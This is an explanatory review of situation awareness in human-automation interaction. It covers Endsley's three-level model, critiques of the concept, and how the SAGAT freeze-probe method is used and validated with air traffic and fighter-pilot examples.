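# Situation awareness in human-automation interaction: how it is measured and how it affects reliance on recommendations

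## What situation awareness is and why automation makes it a concern

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's understanding of what is happening in a changing environment, what it means and what will happen next. The phrase comes from military aviation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, now use it for almost any task that requires keeping up with events, such as controlling air traffic, running a nuclear power plant, fighting a fire or driving in heavy traffic. In many of these tasks, a computer does part of the work and the person becomes an operator, meaning someone who supervises automation, works with it or takes advice from it. An operator who has lost track of events is less likely to notice that the automation has failed or that its advice is wrong. This is a large part of why designers of automated systems care about SA.

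### The definition and its three levels

Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, published the most widely used definition of situation awareness in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review of research on people working with AI, quotes the definition with its three levels marked. Level 1 is perceiving "the elements in the environment" within some stretch of space and time. Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

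Air traffic control makes a good example. Suppose a controller has to keep aircraft at the same altitude at least five nautical miles apart.

- At Level 1 she sees on her display that two aircraft are both at 33,000 feet and both flying at 480 knots, one of them heading east and the other north.
- At Level 2 she understands that their tracks cross, that each aircraft is 40 nautical miles short of the crossing point, and that they are therefore in conflict.
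- At Level 3 she projects when they will lose separation. Each covers eight miles a minute, so they would meet in five minutes. Because they converge at a right angle, the gap between them falls below five miles when each still has about 3.5 miles to go, roughly 27 seconds earlier. She has a little over four and a half minutes.

An air traffic controller can go wrong at any level of situation awareness (SA). She might misread one altitude, read both correctly but miss that the tracks meet, or see the conflict but misjudge its timing because she forgot about a tailwind. Someone could detect each of these errors by asking her a question and checking her answer against the radar record, and most attempts to measure SA objectively start from that fact.

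The knowledge also becomes outdated. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), an article for people who test military equipment, uses a similar controller example to illustrate that the levels form a loop. Once an aircraft has moved, the controller has to perceive its new position and work through the later levels again.

### What Endsley's model adds

A definition in terms of "elements" does not specify which elements count. Endsley dealt with this in her fuller 1995 model. She had already laid out much of that model in a chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), the proceedings of a 1993 conference in Orlando.

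She answers that this depends on the operator's goals. No single list of elements would serve both a fighter pilot and the operator of an automated factory, and even for one pilot the relevant region of airspace grows and shrinks as the task changes. So anyone measuring SA in a given job first has to find out what the job requires people to know. The usual method is goal-directed task analysis, in which the analyst interviews experienced operators, breaks their goals down into decisions, and lists what each decision requires at each of the three levels. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* notes that this takes a lot of time and effort.

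The psychologist Richard Pew, who wrote an introductory chapter for Gilson and colleagues, also noted that experts reviewing an incident at leisure can list everything the crew ideally should have known. The crew could not have known some of it, because no display showed it or no human could have absorbed it in the time. Pew called the rest the obtainable ideal and thought it unfair to judge a crew against anything stricter.

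In the model, attention and working memory limit what a person can absorb. People register colour, movement and simple shapes across the whole visual scene at once, but taking in anything more requires focused attention, which is limited. Endsley cites a 1989 study by Martin Fracker, who found that pilots divided their limited attention among elements according to how much each one helped the task. Better awareness of one element may therefore reduce awareness of another, so a display that improves answers about one part of the scene does not necessarily improve SA overall. Working memory, in which people hold and manipulate information, is also small. Projection loads it most heavily, because the operator has to keep in mind the present state, the future state, the rules that lead from one to the other, and the actions that would suit the result.

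Pew illustrated these limits with the crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit. The crew began their pre-flight checklist properly, but a call from air traffic control interrupted them before they had verified the flaps. Then they were unsure which taxiway to use, the runway direction changed, the weather information came late, and they received an alert for windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They took off without setting the flaps. When the aircraft handled badly, they interpreted the symptoms as windshear, which was fresh in their memory and would have felt similar, and responded accordingly. Pew thought the aircraft could still have become airborne with the right handling.

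The crew had a picture of their situation, but it was wrong. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist who also contributed to the volume by Gilson and colleagues, argued that this is typical. He doubted that the people in such accidents ever completely lacked a view of the world around them, and thought faulty pictures caused far more trouble than missing ones.

Long-term memory lets people get around some of these limits. A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how a system or type of situation works, as distinct from knowledge of its current state. An operator with a good mental model can recognise a pattern and understand almost at once what it means and what will probably happen next, while a novice has to work this out piece by piece in working memory. Endsley points out that a novice might match an expert at Level 1 (perception) but fall far short at Level 2 (comprehension).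 She also draws on Gary Klein's studies of fire commanders, who seldom compared options consciously. They mostly classified the fire and knew from its type how to respond. Relying on mental models in this way can also lead experts to see what they expect to see. For example, a controller may not notice that an aircraft's type differs from the one on its flight strip, which records the aircraft's details.

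The most important part of the model for measurement is that it treats SA as a state of knowledge, separate from the decision and performance that follow it. Endsley's example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down a commercial airliner and killed everyone aboard. The crew's rule was to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. Endsley attributes the error to their belief that this aircraft was hostile, not to the rule. They formed that belief after confusing identification signals and without correct information about the aircraft's changes in altitude. Pew also distinguished SA from the work of acquiring it, which he called situational assessment.

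If knowledge and performance are separate, good SA can make good performance more likely but cannot guarantee it. An operator may know exactly what is coming but have no time to act, or may know very little and succeed by luck. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* therefore warns testers not to conclude that operators had good SA just because they performed well.

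SA is easily confused with workload, trust and expertise. Workload is the mental effort a task demands, and controllers can keep track of their traffic when busy or lose track of it when idle. Trust is an operator's willingness to depend on the automation. It influences SA by affecting where people direct their attention, but a person can trust a system while knowing almost nothing about what it is doing. General expertise lasts from one day to the next, whereas a controller with thirty years' experience who has just returned from a break has no SA until she looks at the screen or hears from a colleague. Writers on AI also use "situational awareness" for a different concept, an AI model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

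### From air combat to automation

Endsley traces the idea of situation awareness to the First World War, when military aviators regarded it as crucial for aircrew. American fighter pilots who had fought in Korea and Vietnam later described it as the quality that decided who survived a dogfight. Human factors researchers began studying it in earnest during the 1980s, as cockpits became more computerized.

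Pew called situation awareness "the Buzz-Word of the 90's", but researchers did not agree on what it was. Hitchcock had collected definitions that ranged from a skill to a "sixth sense". In their foreword, Gilson and colleagues wrote that the term "often seems to mean something different to almost everyone". They also listed the frustrations of the Orlando conference, which were too little data to support the theory, no well-defined research methods and no agreement on measures.

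Endsley's 1995 articles, one on theory and one on measurement, did much to settle the vocabulary. In *Situation Awareness*, a review of the articles and their influence, Wickens (2008) credits them with consolidating the previous decade's research and describes how others then applied the concept to training, error analysis and design. Researchers continued to dispute whether SA is a single measurable thing.

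According to Pew, interest in SA rose suddenly because extensive automation was allegedly taking it away, and specialists in human-machine interaction wanted to restore it.

### Out of the loop

An operator who does a job by hand gains much of her SA from doing it. The controller in the example reads the altitudes and compares the tracks because her job requires it. If software tracks the aircraft, detects conflicts and works out a solution, her job becomes watching the software. The altitudes are still on the display, but she has much less reason to read them, so she may lack the knowledge she needs when the software fails or proposes something odd. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

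Researchers usually give several causes for the loss of situation awareness (SA) under automation. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and a system that nearly always works encourages complacency. Reading a machine's result is more passive than producing it oneself, and the person probably retains less. Automation can also change or remove feedback that the operator used to get from doing the task. Manual skills may fade as well, which makes it harder to take over, even for someone who knows exactly what is going on. Experiments are needed to determine how large the loss of SA is in practice.

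By 1987, Endsley had concluded that people still need SA when a system is automated, because somebody has to oversee it. Automation may even increase that need, while making SA harder to maintain.

Researchers define "out of the loop" differently. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count supervising and monitoring automation as out-of-the-loop performance, so by their definition even an attentive monitor is out of the loop. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found no consensus on what the phrase means for drivers. They propose definitions based on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and how far the driver monitors the situation, with an intermediate category, "on the loop", for a driver who has given up control but is still watching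 the road. The National Academies use "on the loop" more loosely, for situations where events move too fast for anyone to catch an error in advance and the person can only switch the automation off or change how it behaves. Anyone comparing studies has to check which definition each one uses, since a driver watching the road and a driver reading a book are likely to know very different amounts about the situation.

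Situation awareness helps people take over in an emergency, but it also helps them judge advice when nothing has broken down. Suppose the controller's software recommends turning the northbound aircraft left so that it passes behind the other. Researchers call acting on such a recommendation reliance. The turn solves the conflict, but it might also take the aircraft into a thunderstorm. If the controller has kept up with the weather, she can see this. Otherwise, she can only accept or reject the advice on general grounds, such as how often the software has been right before.

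### Knowing the world and knowing the automation

Besides facts about the world, such as the thunderstorm, an operator may need to know facts about the automation, and missing these can contribute to accidents. Slides from February 2000 by SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, describe the out-of-the-loop problem as difficulty keeping track of both the state of the automation and the state of the system it controls. They list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case of confusion about the automation. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses a little under 900 feet per minute, so the rate they may have entered was nearly four times as fast. A pilot could know the terrain and the weather thoroughly and still make this mistake, because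 it concerns whether the autopilot is set to treat the number as a rate or an angle.

The National Academies treat awareness of an AI system as a research problem in its own right. They list many things an operator might need to know about the system, including its status, goals, confidence and projected actions, its ability to do the task, and the validity of its underlying data.

Designers can therefore give operators two kinds of information. World-state information describes the operator's environment, such as the weather or the positions of vehicles. Transparency information describes the automation's goal, how it reached its advice and the results it predicts. Displays often include both, but they give the operator different grounds for accepting or refusing a recommendation. A controller with a weather display can see the storm and refuse the turn, even if she doesn't know how the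 software chose it. If she had only a full account of the software's reasoning, she might learn that it ignores weather but still not know that there is a storm.

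## Whether situation awareness is one measurable thing

To show that a weather display improves a controller's SA, a researcher needs a way to find out what the controller knows and a reason to treat the controller's answers as measurements of a single thing. Researchers disagree about both. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, lists definitions of SA as knowledge in working memory, as a product of information processing, and as consciousness directed at the outside world. Some researchers use the term for the process of becoming aware, some for the resulting knowledge, and some for both. Others doubt that SA is more than a collective name for perception, memory and other abilities that psychologists already study separately.

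Critics have mostly had Endsley's version in mind, in which SA is the resulting knowledge.

### Circular explanations

Suppose an air traffic controller fails to keep two aircraft apart, and an investigator writes that she lost situation awareness. If his only evidence is that she failed to keep them apart, he has just renamed the error.

In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), the psychologist John Flach warned against treating situation awareness (SA) as a cause inside a person's head, which he called a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer". He accepted SA as a description because it drew attention to how closely people and their surroundings interact. In a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), he developed his objection by comparing SA to caloric, a substance that scientists once believed flowed from hot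 objects to cold ones. They explained differences in temperature by differences in caloric, much as an investigator might explain differences in awareness by differences in SA. Scientists no longer believe caloric exists, but the calorie is still a useful unit.

Charles Billings was blunter in a commentary on the same conference, writing that deficient SA "doesn't 'cause' anything". He was willing to consider causes such as faulty spatial perception, diverted attention or too little time to get the data.

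The usual reply is that researchers can measure SA separately from the outcome. To escape the circle, though, a measure has to meet some fairly strict conditions:

- The researcher decides what the operator ought to know before seeing how well she performs. Pew makes this a requirement in his chapter, for the obtainable ideal as well as the full one.
- The researcher scores her answers against the true state of the task, such as the radar record, and ignores whether things turned out well.
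- The score can disagree with the outcome. Some operators who make an error must be able to show that they knew what was happening.

Reaction time can easily fall short as a measure of SA. Pew describes an experiment in which Busquets and colleagues compared navigation displays for pilots approaching an airport with two runways. A second aircraft seemed to be heading for the other runway, then turned towards the pilot's own runway just as he was about to reach final approach. The researchers timed his avoiding action, which Pew considered very clearly a measure of SA. This is a sensible way to compare displays, but a pilot might react slowly because he had not seen the other aircraft, because he had seen it and expected it to turn back, or because he hesitated over what to do. A researcher who infers poor SA from the slow reaction, and then explains the slow reaction by poor SA, is reasoning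 in a circle.

A researcher could get separate evidence by asking the pilot, just before the other aircraft turned, where that aircraft was. Such a question, called a probe, concerns the current or future situation, and the researcher can check the answer against the true state of the task. If controllers who answer probes badly go on to lose separation more often, this confirms a prediction that could have failed.

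That still would not prove that missing knowledge caused the errors, since a tired controller might do badly at both. A better test would be to change what controllers know, perhaps by pointing out the crossing tracks to half of them, and see whether that half makes fewer errors. If so, the natural explanation would be that the other half had not noticed the crossing tracks, and saying that they also had low SA would add very little. Billings's point therefore holds in a modest form, because particular gaps in knowledge cause errors, and SA is a name for the whole collection.

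So the reply holds for experiments that use probes or some equally independent measure, but not for an accident report that infers lost SA from the accident itself. In her chapter for the volume by Garland and Endsley, Endsley cites a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6% involved poor decisions by crews who seemed to have adequate SA. Analysts evidently do not blame every error on SA, but they also had to judge those crews' awareness after the event, without probes.

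### The charge that SA is a folk model

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued more broadly that human factors is prone to folk models, everyday explanations that have come to sound scientific. According to them, such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, cannot be falsified, and are easily applied to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to rely less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

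Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to stop checking automation that usually works. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens read the criticism as applying to SA, workload and trust as well, and replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They described SA as a continuous diagnosis of the state of a changing world, distinct from attention, memory and the decision that follows. They cited many experiments and argued that researchers could assess SA with objective, physiological and subjective measures.

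Probes are a good answer to the complaint about labels. They break "what the controller knows" into items such as the altitude of one aircraft or the time until two aircraft conflict, which are the measurable specifics that Dekker and Hollnagel asked for. The difficulty returns when a researcher adds the items into one score. Two controllers might each score 70%, even though one knows every altitude but has missed a conflict and the other has seen the conflict but is vague about distant traffic. The first controller's gap is much more serious. Billings reports that David Meister, another speaker at Daytona Beach, called SA a "lumping concept", and that description fits a total score.

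It is harder to judge whether SA is falsifiable, because only claims that use a concept can be falsified. For example, an experiment could falsify the claim that operators who monitor automation answer fewer probes correctly than operators who do the task by hand. The claim that good SA improves performance is harder to falsify because the link is only probabilistic. If researchers can attribute any mismatch between SA and performance to poor strategy, lack of training or luck after seeing the data, they will never have to give up the claim.

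Two of Endsley's examples suggest a remedy. She notes that a disoriented pilot is more likely to crash at low altitude than at high altitude, and that not knowing about an opponent may matter little if the opponent is equally ignorant. Researchers can turn these examples into predictions about when SA should matter most. The first prediction would fail if disoriented pilots did no worse at low altitude.

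The argument from several kinds of measure is weaker than it seems. When Salmon and colleagues used three methods on the same people, the results did not correlate significantly, which would be surprising if all three measured the same thing.

Researchers now apply SA to sport, surgery, process control and the emergency services, which risks overgeneralising the concept. Endsley partly guards against this by insisting that researchers work out afresh what each job requires people to know. But that doesn't justify saying that a surgeon who answers 80% of her probes correctly has as much SA as a pilot who answers 80% of his. Parasuraman and colleagues make a strong case that researchers can measure particular pieces of an operator's knowledge, but a much weaker case that these pieces add up to a single quantity.

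### Whether the levels form a sequence

Many readers take Endsley's levels for steps because she numbered them. IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness*, for example, says, "Each level depends on those below it". Critics objected that people do not work through a situation in a fixed order. What people already understand affects where they look, and they often grasp the general picture before the details.

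Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that criticisms of her model rested on misreadings. In her model, someone who can project events has better SA than someone who can only read the gauges, but people don't have to go through the levels in strict order. An operator can use her understanding to decide what to look at next, or fill in a missing fact from her mental model and reach a correct Level 2 understanding without complete Level 1 perception. Wickens (2015) agreed with Endsley about the misreadings.

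This is a convincing account of what Endsley meant, since mental models already had this role in her 1995 theory. But it means the model predicts less. Suppose 40 operators at a chemical plant can see that a reactor is getting hotter but have not noticed the coolant flow. A researcher asks them whether the coolant pump is failing, which it is. If comprehension strictly required perceiving the flow, they could only guess, and about 20 would be right. If 35 were right, the strict version would be false. The looser version is compatible with either result, because the operators may or may not know that a failing pump is the usual reason for a hot reactor.

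Endsley's model makes a testable prediction only if researchers specify in advance who holds which default assumption. If experienced operators assume that a pump failure causes overheating, they should do better than chance when the pump has failed. They should do worse than chance when the reactor overheats for an unusual reason while the pump runs normally, because their assumption misleads them. Novices without a default assumption should stay near chance in both cases. If experience made no difference to either result, that would be evidence against the model.

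A correct answer at Level 3 (projection) doesn't show that the operator perceived the underlying data, so a researcher who wants to measure perception has to ask about it separately. Projection is also hard to score. Wickens singled out Level 3 as both important and challenging, and one challenge is that an operator who foresees overheating will normally prevent it, so her forecast won't come true. A fair score would have to compare the forecast with what would have happened if she had done nothing.

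### Whose awareness it is

The remaining objection is about where SA is located. Endsley places it in one person's knowledge. Kip Smith and Peter Hancock, whom she quotes in the volume by Garland and Endsley, define it as "adaptive, externally directed consciousness". They build on Ulric Neisser's account of perception as a cycle, in which a person's knowledge directs her attention and what she then sees changes her knowledge. On this view, SA belongs to the coupling between person and environment. Flach, who thought along similar lines, compared the two to populations of foxes and rabbits. Neither population determines the other, and a biologist has to study them as one system.

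Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker propose a theory of distributed SA, in which the awareness needed for a task is spread across all the people and equipment involved, and no one person holds it. *Let the reader decide* (2015) presents this as a new paradigm.

The chemical plant example shows what a researcher would measure under each view. The reactor is heating up because the coolant pump is failing. An operator is watching the displays, a technician is working near the pump, a sensor is sending the coolant flow to the alarm software, and the previous shift wrote in the log that the pump was noisy.

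A researcher following Endsley would ask the operator what the temperature is, why it is rising, and when it will reach the limit.

A researcher following Smith and Hancock would study how the operator and the plant change together. For example, the researcher might observe whether the operator checks the coolant flow sooner when the temperature starts to climb, and whether she acts in time. The researcher might then introduce a different fault to see whether the operator adapts. Endsley points out that this requires a standard of good performance for that particular environment. The measure is therefore closer to performance than a probe is, which makes the circular reasoning that worried Flach harder to avoid.

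A researcher studying distributed situation awareness would map which person or device had each piece of information, minute by minute, and whether it reached whoever needed it. Records of what people said and did can supply much of this map, so the researcher doesn't have to interrupt the work.

These methods can give opposite results for the same event. The operator might answer all three probes wrongly while the technician hears the pump and switches to a spare in time, in which case the operator had poor SA but the system as a whole still worked. Or she might answer every probe correctly but forget to tell the technician, who starts dismantling the spare. The system then fails because of a single missed exchange, even though her own SA was good.

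Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016), in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, applied distributed SA to Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. They concluded that the crew, cockpit and aeroplane systems together had lost SA, rather than the crew alone. Salmon therefore advises investigators to examine why the system's awareness failed instead of who lost it. In his experience, the fault usually lies in how people and machines exchange information. In *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), he and his colleagues answer Dekker on the same grounds, writing that they would agree with him if SA really were about finding the broken component.

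This is fairer to pilots and directs attention to things a designer can fix, but it doesn't remove the circularity. If the analyst infers the loss of SA from the crash, "the system lost SA" explains no more than "the pilot lost SA". The analyst still has to establish, from evidence other than the crash, what information should have been where. The word "awareness" is also odd here, because a flow sensor has a reading but doesn't understand it or expect anything to follow from it. An analyst could describe the same map as a flow of information without losing anything. Salmon and Plant (2022), in *Distributed situation awareness*, stretch the word further by discussing the awareness of technologies and even of societies.

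Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) conclude in *State-Of-Science* that no one approach suits every problem, a more accommodating view than that of *Let the reader decide*. That seems right. To find out why an operator accepted a bad recommendation, the natural thing to measure is what she knew at that moment, because she made the choice. A map of the system is more useful for finding out why the relevant fact never reached her.

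### Sorting errors after the event

Researchers have also used the three levels to classify errors in incident reports. In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Endsley traced 76% of pilots' SA errors to perception, which leaves 24% for comprehension and projection together. The classification they used is Endsley's, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* later applied it to hospital incidents. It has these categories:

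- **Level 1:** the data was unavailable, the data was hard to detect, the person failed to monitor it, misperceived it or forgot it.
- **Level 2:** the person had no mental model or an incomplete one, used the wrong one, or relied too much on default values.
- **Level 3:** the person had no mental model or an incomplete one, or expected current trends to continue for too long.

The 76% includes errors that no amount of attention would have prevented, because "data was not available" counts as a perception error, so the figure is not a measure of inattention. Billings treats unavailable information as a design problem, but considers training or better presentation when the information was there and the operator did not take it in. Choosing a remedy therefore requires the breakdown within Level 1. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is also uncertain, because a missing mental model appears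 under both.

Reports also give little information about how common each kind of error is, because nobody reports the many flights on which a pilot missed something without consequence. Suppose pilots overlook altitude changes 1,000 times and misunderstand them another 1,000 times. If 3% of the oversights and 1% of the misunderstandings lead to a report, the files will contain 30 perception errors and 10 comprehension errors. Perception errors will then make up 75% of the reported errors, although both kinds were equally common.

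Hindsight may also distort the coding. Flach cites research showing that people who know how something turned out overestimate how well they could have predicted it. A coder who knows that the aircraft left its assigned altitude will find the altitude reading conspicuous, and may record a failure to monitor when the pilot had good reason to be looking elsewhere. The coder also can't tell whether a pilot who never saw the reading would have understood it, so errors of perception may hide weaknesses in comprehension.

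Such coding can still suggest what to test. If many reports describe pilots missing the same indication, a designer has reason to make it more prominent and then check with probes whether pilots notice it. Researchers could also make the coding more trustworthy by giving coders only the part of each report that precedes the error and mixing in records of uneventful flights. If coders find as many lapses in the uneventful flights, the lapses they found do not explain the errors in the others.

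## Probes given while the task is frozen

The most direct way to find out what an operator knows is to stop the task, hide the displays and ask her. Researchers call a question asked this way a freeze probe. Endsley introduced the best-known method of this kind, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in 1987 for fighter pilots in simulators at the aircraft manufacturer Northrop. "Global" means the probes cover everything the operator needs to know, not just the items that interest the researcher. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, in *Situation Awareness Measurement*, reviewed seventeen techniques and found that SAGAT was the most widely used and had the most validation evidence.

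### Deciding what to ask

A SAGAT study begins with a goal-directed task analysis, which produces a hierarchy of goals, decisions and information needs. For an air traffic controller, one branch might look like this:

- Goal: keep aircraft safely apart
  - Decision: does either of these aircraft need to turn, and how soon?
    - Level 1 (perception): altitude, position, heading and speed of each aircraft
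    - Level 2 (comprehension): which aircraft are in conflict
    - Level 3 (projection): time until they lose separation

The researcher then writes probes from the bottom three lines. Working from the whole hierarchy makes it harder to bias a comparison by accident. Someone testing a new altitude display might otherwise ask only about altitude, where the display is most likely to help, and never discover that controllers have stopped noticing speeds.

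The analysis is a large part of the work SAGAT requires. Endsley and Mark Rodgers published one for en route air traffic control in 1994, and analyses exist for several other jobs, but *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* warns that testers will have to do their own for jobs not yet covered. Endsley thinks the work is worthwhile because designers can use the same list to decide what a display should show.

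Each probe needs a scoring rule, which the researcher should fix before seeing any answers. Here is one probe for each level:

| Level | Probe | Correct if the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the altitude of the aircraft marked on this map? | is within 500 feet of the logged altitude |
| 2 | Which pairs of aircraft, if any, are in conflict? | names every pair in conflict and no others |
| 3 | If no aircraft changes course or speed, how long will it be before any two are less than five miles apart? (Answer "never" if this will not happen.) | is within 20 seconds of the time calculated from the logged positions and speeds |

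The two aircraft in the earlier example are both at 33,000 feet and will lose separation in about 4 minutes 33 seconds. The first rule accepts altitudes from 32,500 to 33,500 feet, and the third accepts times from roughly 4:13 to 4:53. A tolerance of 30 seconds would be too generous here because it would also accept five minutes, when the aircraft would collide. A controller who had confused the collision with the loss of separation would then pass.

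The third probe does not name the two aircraft, because that would tell a controller who had missed the conflict that there was one, and she could use this to answer the second probe. It includes the condition that no aircraft changes course or speed because good operators act to prevent the problems they foresee.

### Stopping the task

Endsley describes the procedure in her SAGAT chapter in Garland and Endsley's volume. Participants first practise answering probes, and three to five practice freezes are usually enough. In the real trials, the simulator stops at random moments, because participants in earlier work noticed when freezes followed particular events and could prepare for them. Endsley avoids freezes in the first three to five minutes, so that participants have time to build a picture of the situation, and leaves at least a minute between freezes.

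At each freeze, all the displays go blank. If there are several participants, they all stop together and may not talk. A computer presents probes drawn at random from the full set and records the true state of the simulation at that moment. If the computer cannot determine the correct answer to a probe, such as which enemy aircraft poses the greatest threat, an expert with access to all the information provides it. After a fixed time, perhaps two minutes, the task resumes whether or not everyone has finished.

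Endsley encourages participants to guess when they are unsure, because operators also act on default assumptions in real work. A probe left blank counts as wrong, but a probe the computer did not present isn't counted. Guessing inflates the scores. On a probe with four options, if 47% of a group know the answer and the rest guess blindly, the group will score about 60%.

Freeze probes require a task that the researcher can stop, so they are mainly suited to simulators. Interrupting a real flight or battle would be disruptive and possibly dangerous. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* suggests that military testers add a short, tightly controlled exercise of less than a day to a longer field test, and freeze only that exercise. Endsley mentions that one pilot could be questioned in flight while another flies the aircraft, but only with extreme caution. Some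 researchers have instead filmed a nuclear control room and stopped the film to question people watching it, but a viewer's SA may differ from that of someone doing the job.

### Scoring and precision

Researchers should analyse each probe separately before combining scores, because a design can improve awareness of one item and reduce awareness of another. Endsley found that a three-dimensional display improved pilots' awareness of altitude but reduced their awareness of other aircraft's distance and direction. An average across the three could have shown no change.

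The price of analysing probes separately is that each one has few answers. Suppose 12 controllers each go through 3 freezes, and the altitude probe appears every time. That gives 36 answers. If 60% are correct and the answers are independent, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 36) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 44% to 76%. If the computer has time for only half the probes at each freeze, the altitude probe will get about 18 answers and the standard error will rise to nearly 12 points. Endsley recommends 30 to 60 answers per probe for each design, which would give standard errors of about 9 and 6 points at the same level of accuracy.

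But three answers from the same controller are not independent. A controller who habitually checks altitudes will tend to get the altitude probe right at every freeze, while one who relies on the conflict-detection software may get it wrong every time. If every controller's result were the same at all three freezes, the 36 answers would carry no more information than 12, and the standard error would be 14 points. If the correlation between a controller's answers is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6, and the standard error is about 10 points. Answers from different people at the same freeze can also be correlated, because some moments are confusing for everyone.

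Having each controller use both displays helps, because her habits then affect both scores and largely cancel out in the difference. Endsley suggests several statistical tests for such data, including Cochran's Q, which is meant for right-or-wrong answers from the same people under different conditions. She also suggests an arcsine transformation, which makes the scores more suitable for analysis of variance but doesn't correct for the dependence between answers. A regression that estimates each person's general tendency to answer correctly would account for that dependence directly.

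Testing many probes also produces false positives. A researcher who compares two equally good displays on 26 probes, at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about one significant difference by chance.

### Endsley's tests of the freeze

Endsley tested whether stopping a task to ask about it disturbs the task, and whether the answers fade from memory while the participant works through the probes. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) reports that neither happened. Her earlier chapter for Gilson and colleagues gives the designs and numbers.

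In the memory experiment, twelve former military fighter pilots, who averaged 3,310 flying hours, fought simulated air battles in two teams of six. In each battle two aircraft faced four. The simulator stopped once at a random point, and each pilot answered all 26 probes in random order, so the same probe came up seconds after the freeze for some pilots and minutes after for others. Fifteen battles with six pilots each produced about 90 answers per probe. Endsley could score only ten of the probes, because the simulator had no suitable data for eleven and the other five required subjective judgement.

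For each of the ten, she plotted error size against time since the freeze. If the pilots had been holding the information in short-term memory, which fades within about 30 seconds without rehearsal, the errors should have grown quickly. None of the ten slopes differed significantly from zero, even though some answers came five or six minutes after the freeze.

Endsley's explanation is that experts store information that matters to their task in long-term memory, unlike the nonsense words people try to remember in many laboratory studies. She also notes that the pilots were thinking about the battle the whole time, and that a delay or a different task before the probes might have interfered with their memory.

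A flat line shows that errors did not grow after the first answers, but a pilot could have lost some details in the few seconds between the screens going blank and his first answer. The line would also be flat for any item that the pilots had never known and had guessed. The ten probes concerned things like heading, airspeed, fuel and altitude, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether comprehension and projection last through a long freeze.

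The second experiment tested whether freezes affect performance. Twenty-five pilots formed five teams of six, with some pilots serving on more than one team. Each team flew 18 battles with freezes and 6 without, for 120 battles in all. Each battle with freezes had one, two or three, each lasting half a minute, one minute or two minutes. Endsley counted how many aircraft the two-aircraft side shot down and how many it lost.

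Neither count differed significantly between battles with and without freezes, and neither depended significantly on the number or length of the freezes. The effect of freeze length on kills came closest to significance, F(3, 116) = 2.16, p ≈ 0.10. Some pilots resumed in the middle of the sentence the freeze had interrupted, and pilots often could not remember afterwards whether there had been a freeze.

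Because both sides were frozen together, any harm to one might have cancelled out harm to the other. A later experiment, which Endsley describes in the volume by Garland and Endsley, avoided this by using computer-controlled opponents. It also tested whether merely expecting a freeze changes what pilots do. Six pilots each flew 15 missions. In a third of them, Endsley told the pilots there would be no freeze. In the rest, she told them there might be one, and in half of those the simulator did stop, for two minutes. The number of kills was almost identical in all three conditions (p = 0.86). Pilots died slightly more often when they expected a freeze that never came, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22).

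These results make a large disturbance unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. If pilots died in about half of the 30 missions in each condition, the difference in death rate between two conditions would have a standard error of 13 percentage points, so freezes would have had to change the rate by about 25 points to produce a significant result. The true uncertainty is probably different, because the analysis treated 90 missions by six pilots as 90 independent events. Endsley herself viewed the earlier results "with some caution" and advised researchers who also want to measure performance to run some trials without freezes.

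### Whether freezing tests memory

A freeze probe asks about something the operator can no longer see, so an obvious objection is that it tests memory. R. M. Taylor and S. J. Selcon, who studied pilots' SA for the Royal Air Force, complained in the volume by Gilson and colleagues that the reasoning was circular. They said researchers assumed that SA involved memory, measured it by how accurately people recalled things, and then took good recall as a sign of good SA.

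An experiment by Cleotilde Gonzalez and Jason Wimisberg gives the objection some support. *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, by Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, summarises it. Participants played a computer simulation over several days. At intervals the researchers stopped it and asked about the situation, with the display either covered or still visible. They also measured participants' working memory. People with better working memory scored higher, but only when the display was covered. The link was stronger for perception than for projection, and it weakened as participants gained practice.

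This may be because covering the display adds a memory test that has nothing to do with the task. Alternatively, people with better working memory may keep track of events better during the task, as Endsley's model predicts, and the difference disappears with the display visible because anyone can look up the answer. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. However, practice improved scores only when the display was covered, so covering it revealed learning that the other method missed.

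Practice weakens the link between working memory and probe scores, so the link is less of a concern in studies of experienced operators. It is a serious problem in studies that train students for only half an hour, because a difference in their scores may partly reflect a difference in memory. Researchers who have to use novices could measure working memory and check whether it explains the result.

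### Whether freezing cues attention

Probes might also teach participants what to watch. A controller who has guessed at an aircraft's speed may start checking speeds when the task resumes, so her later answers will overstate what she would normally know.

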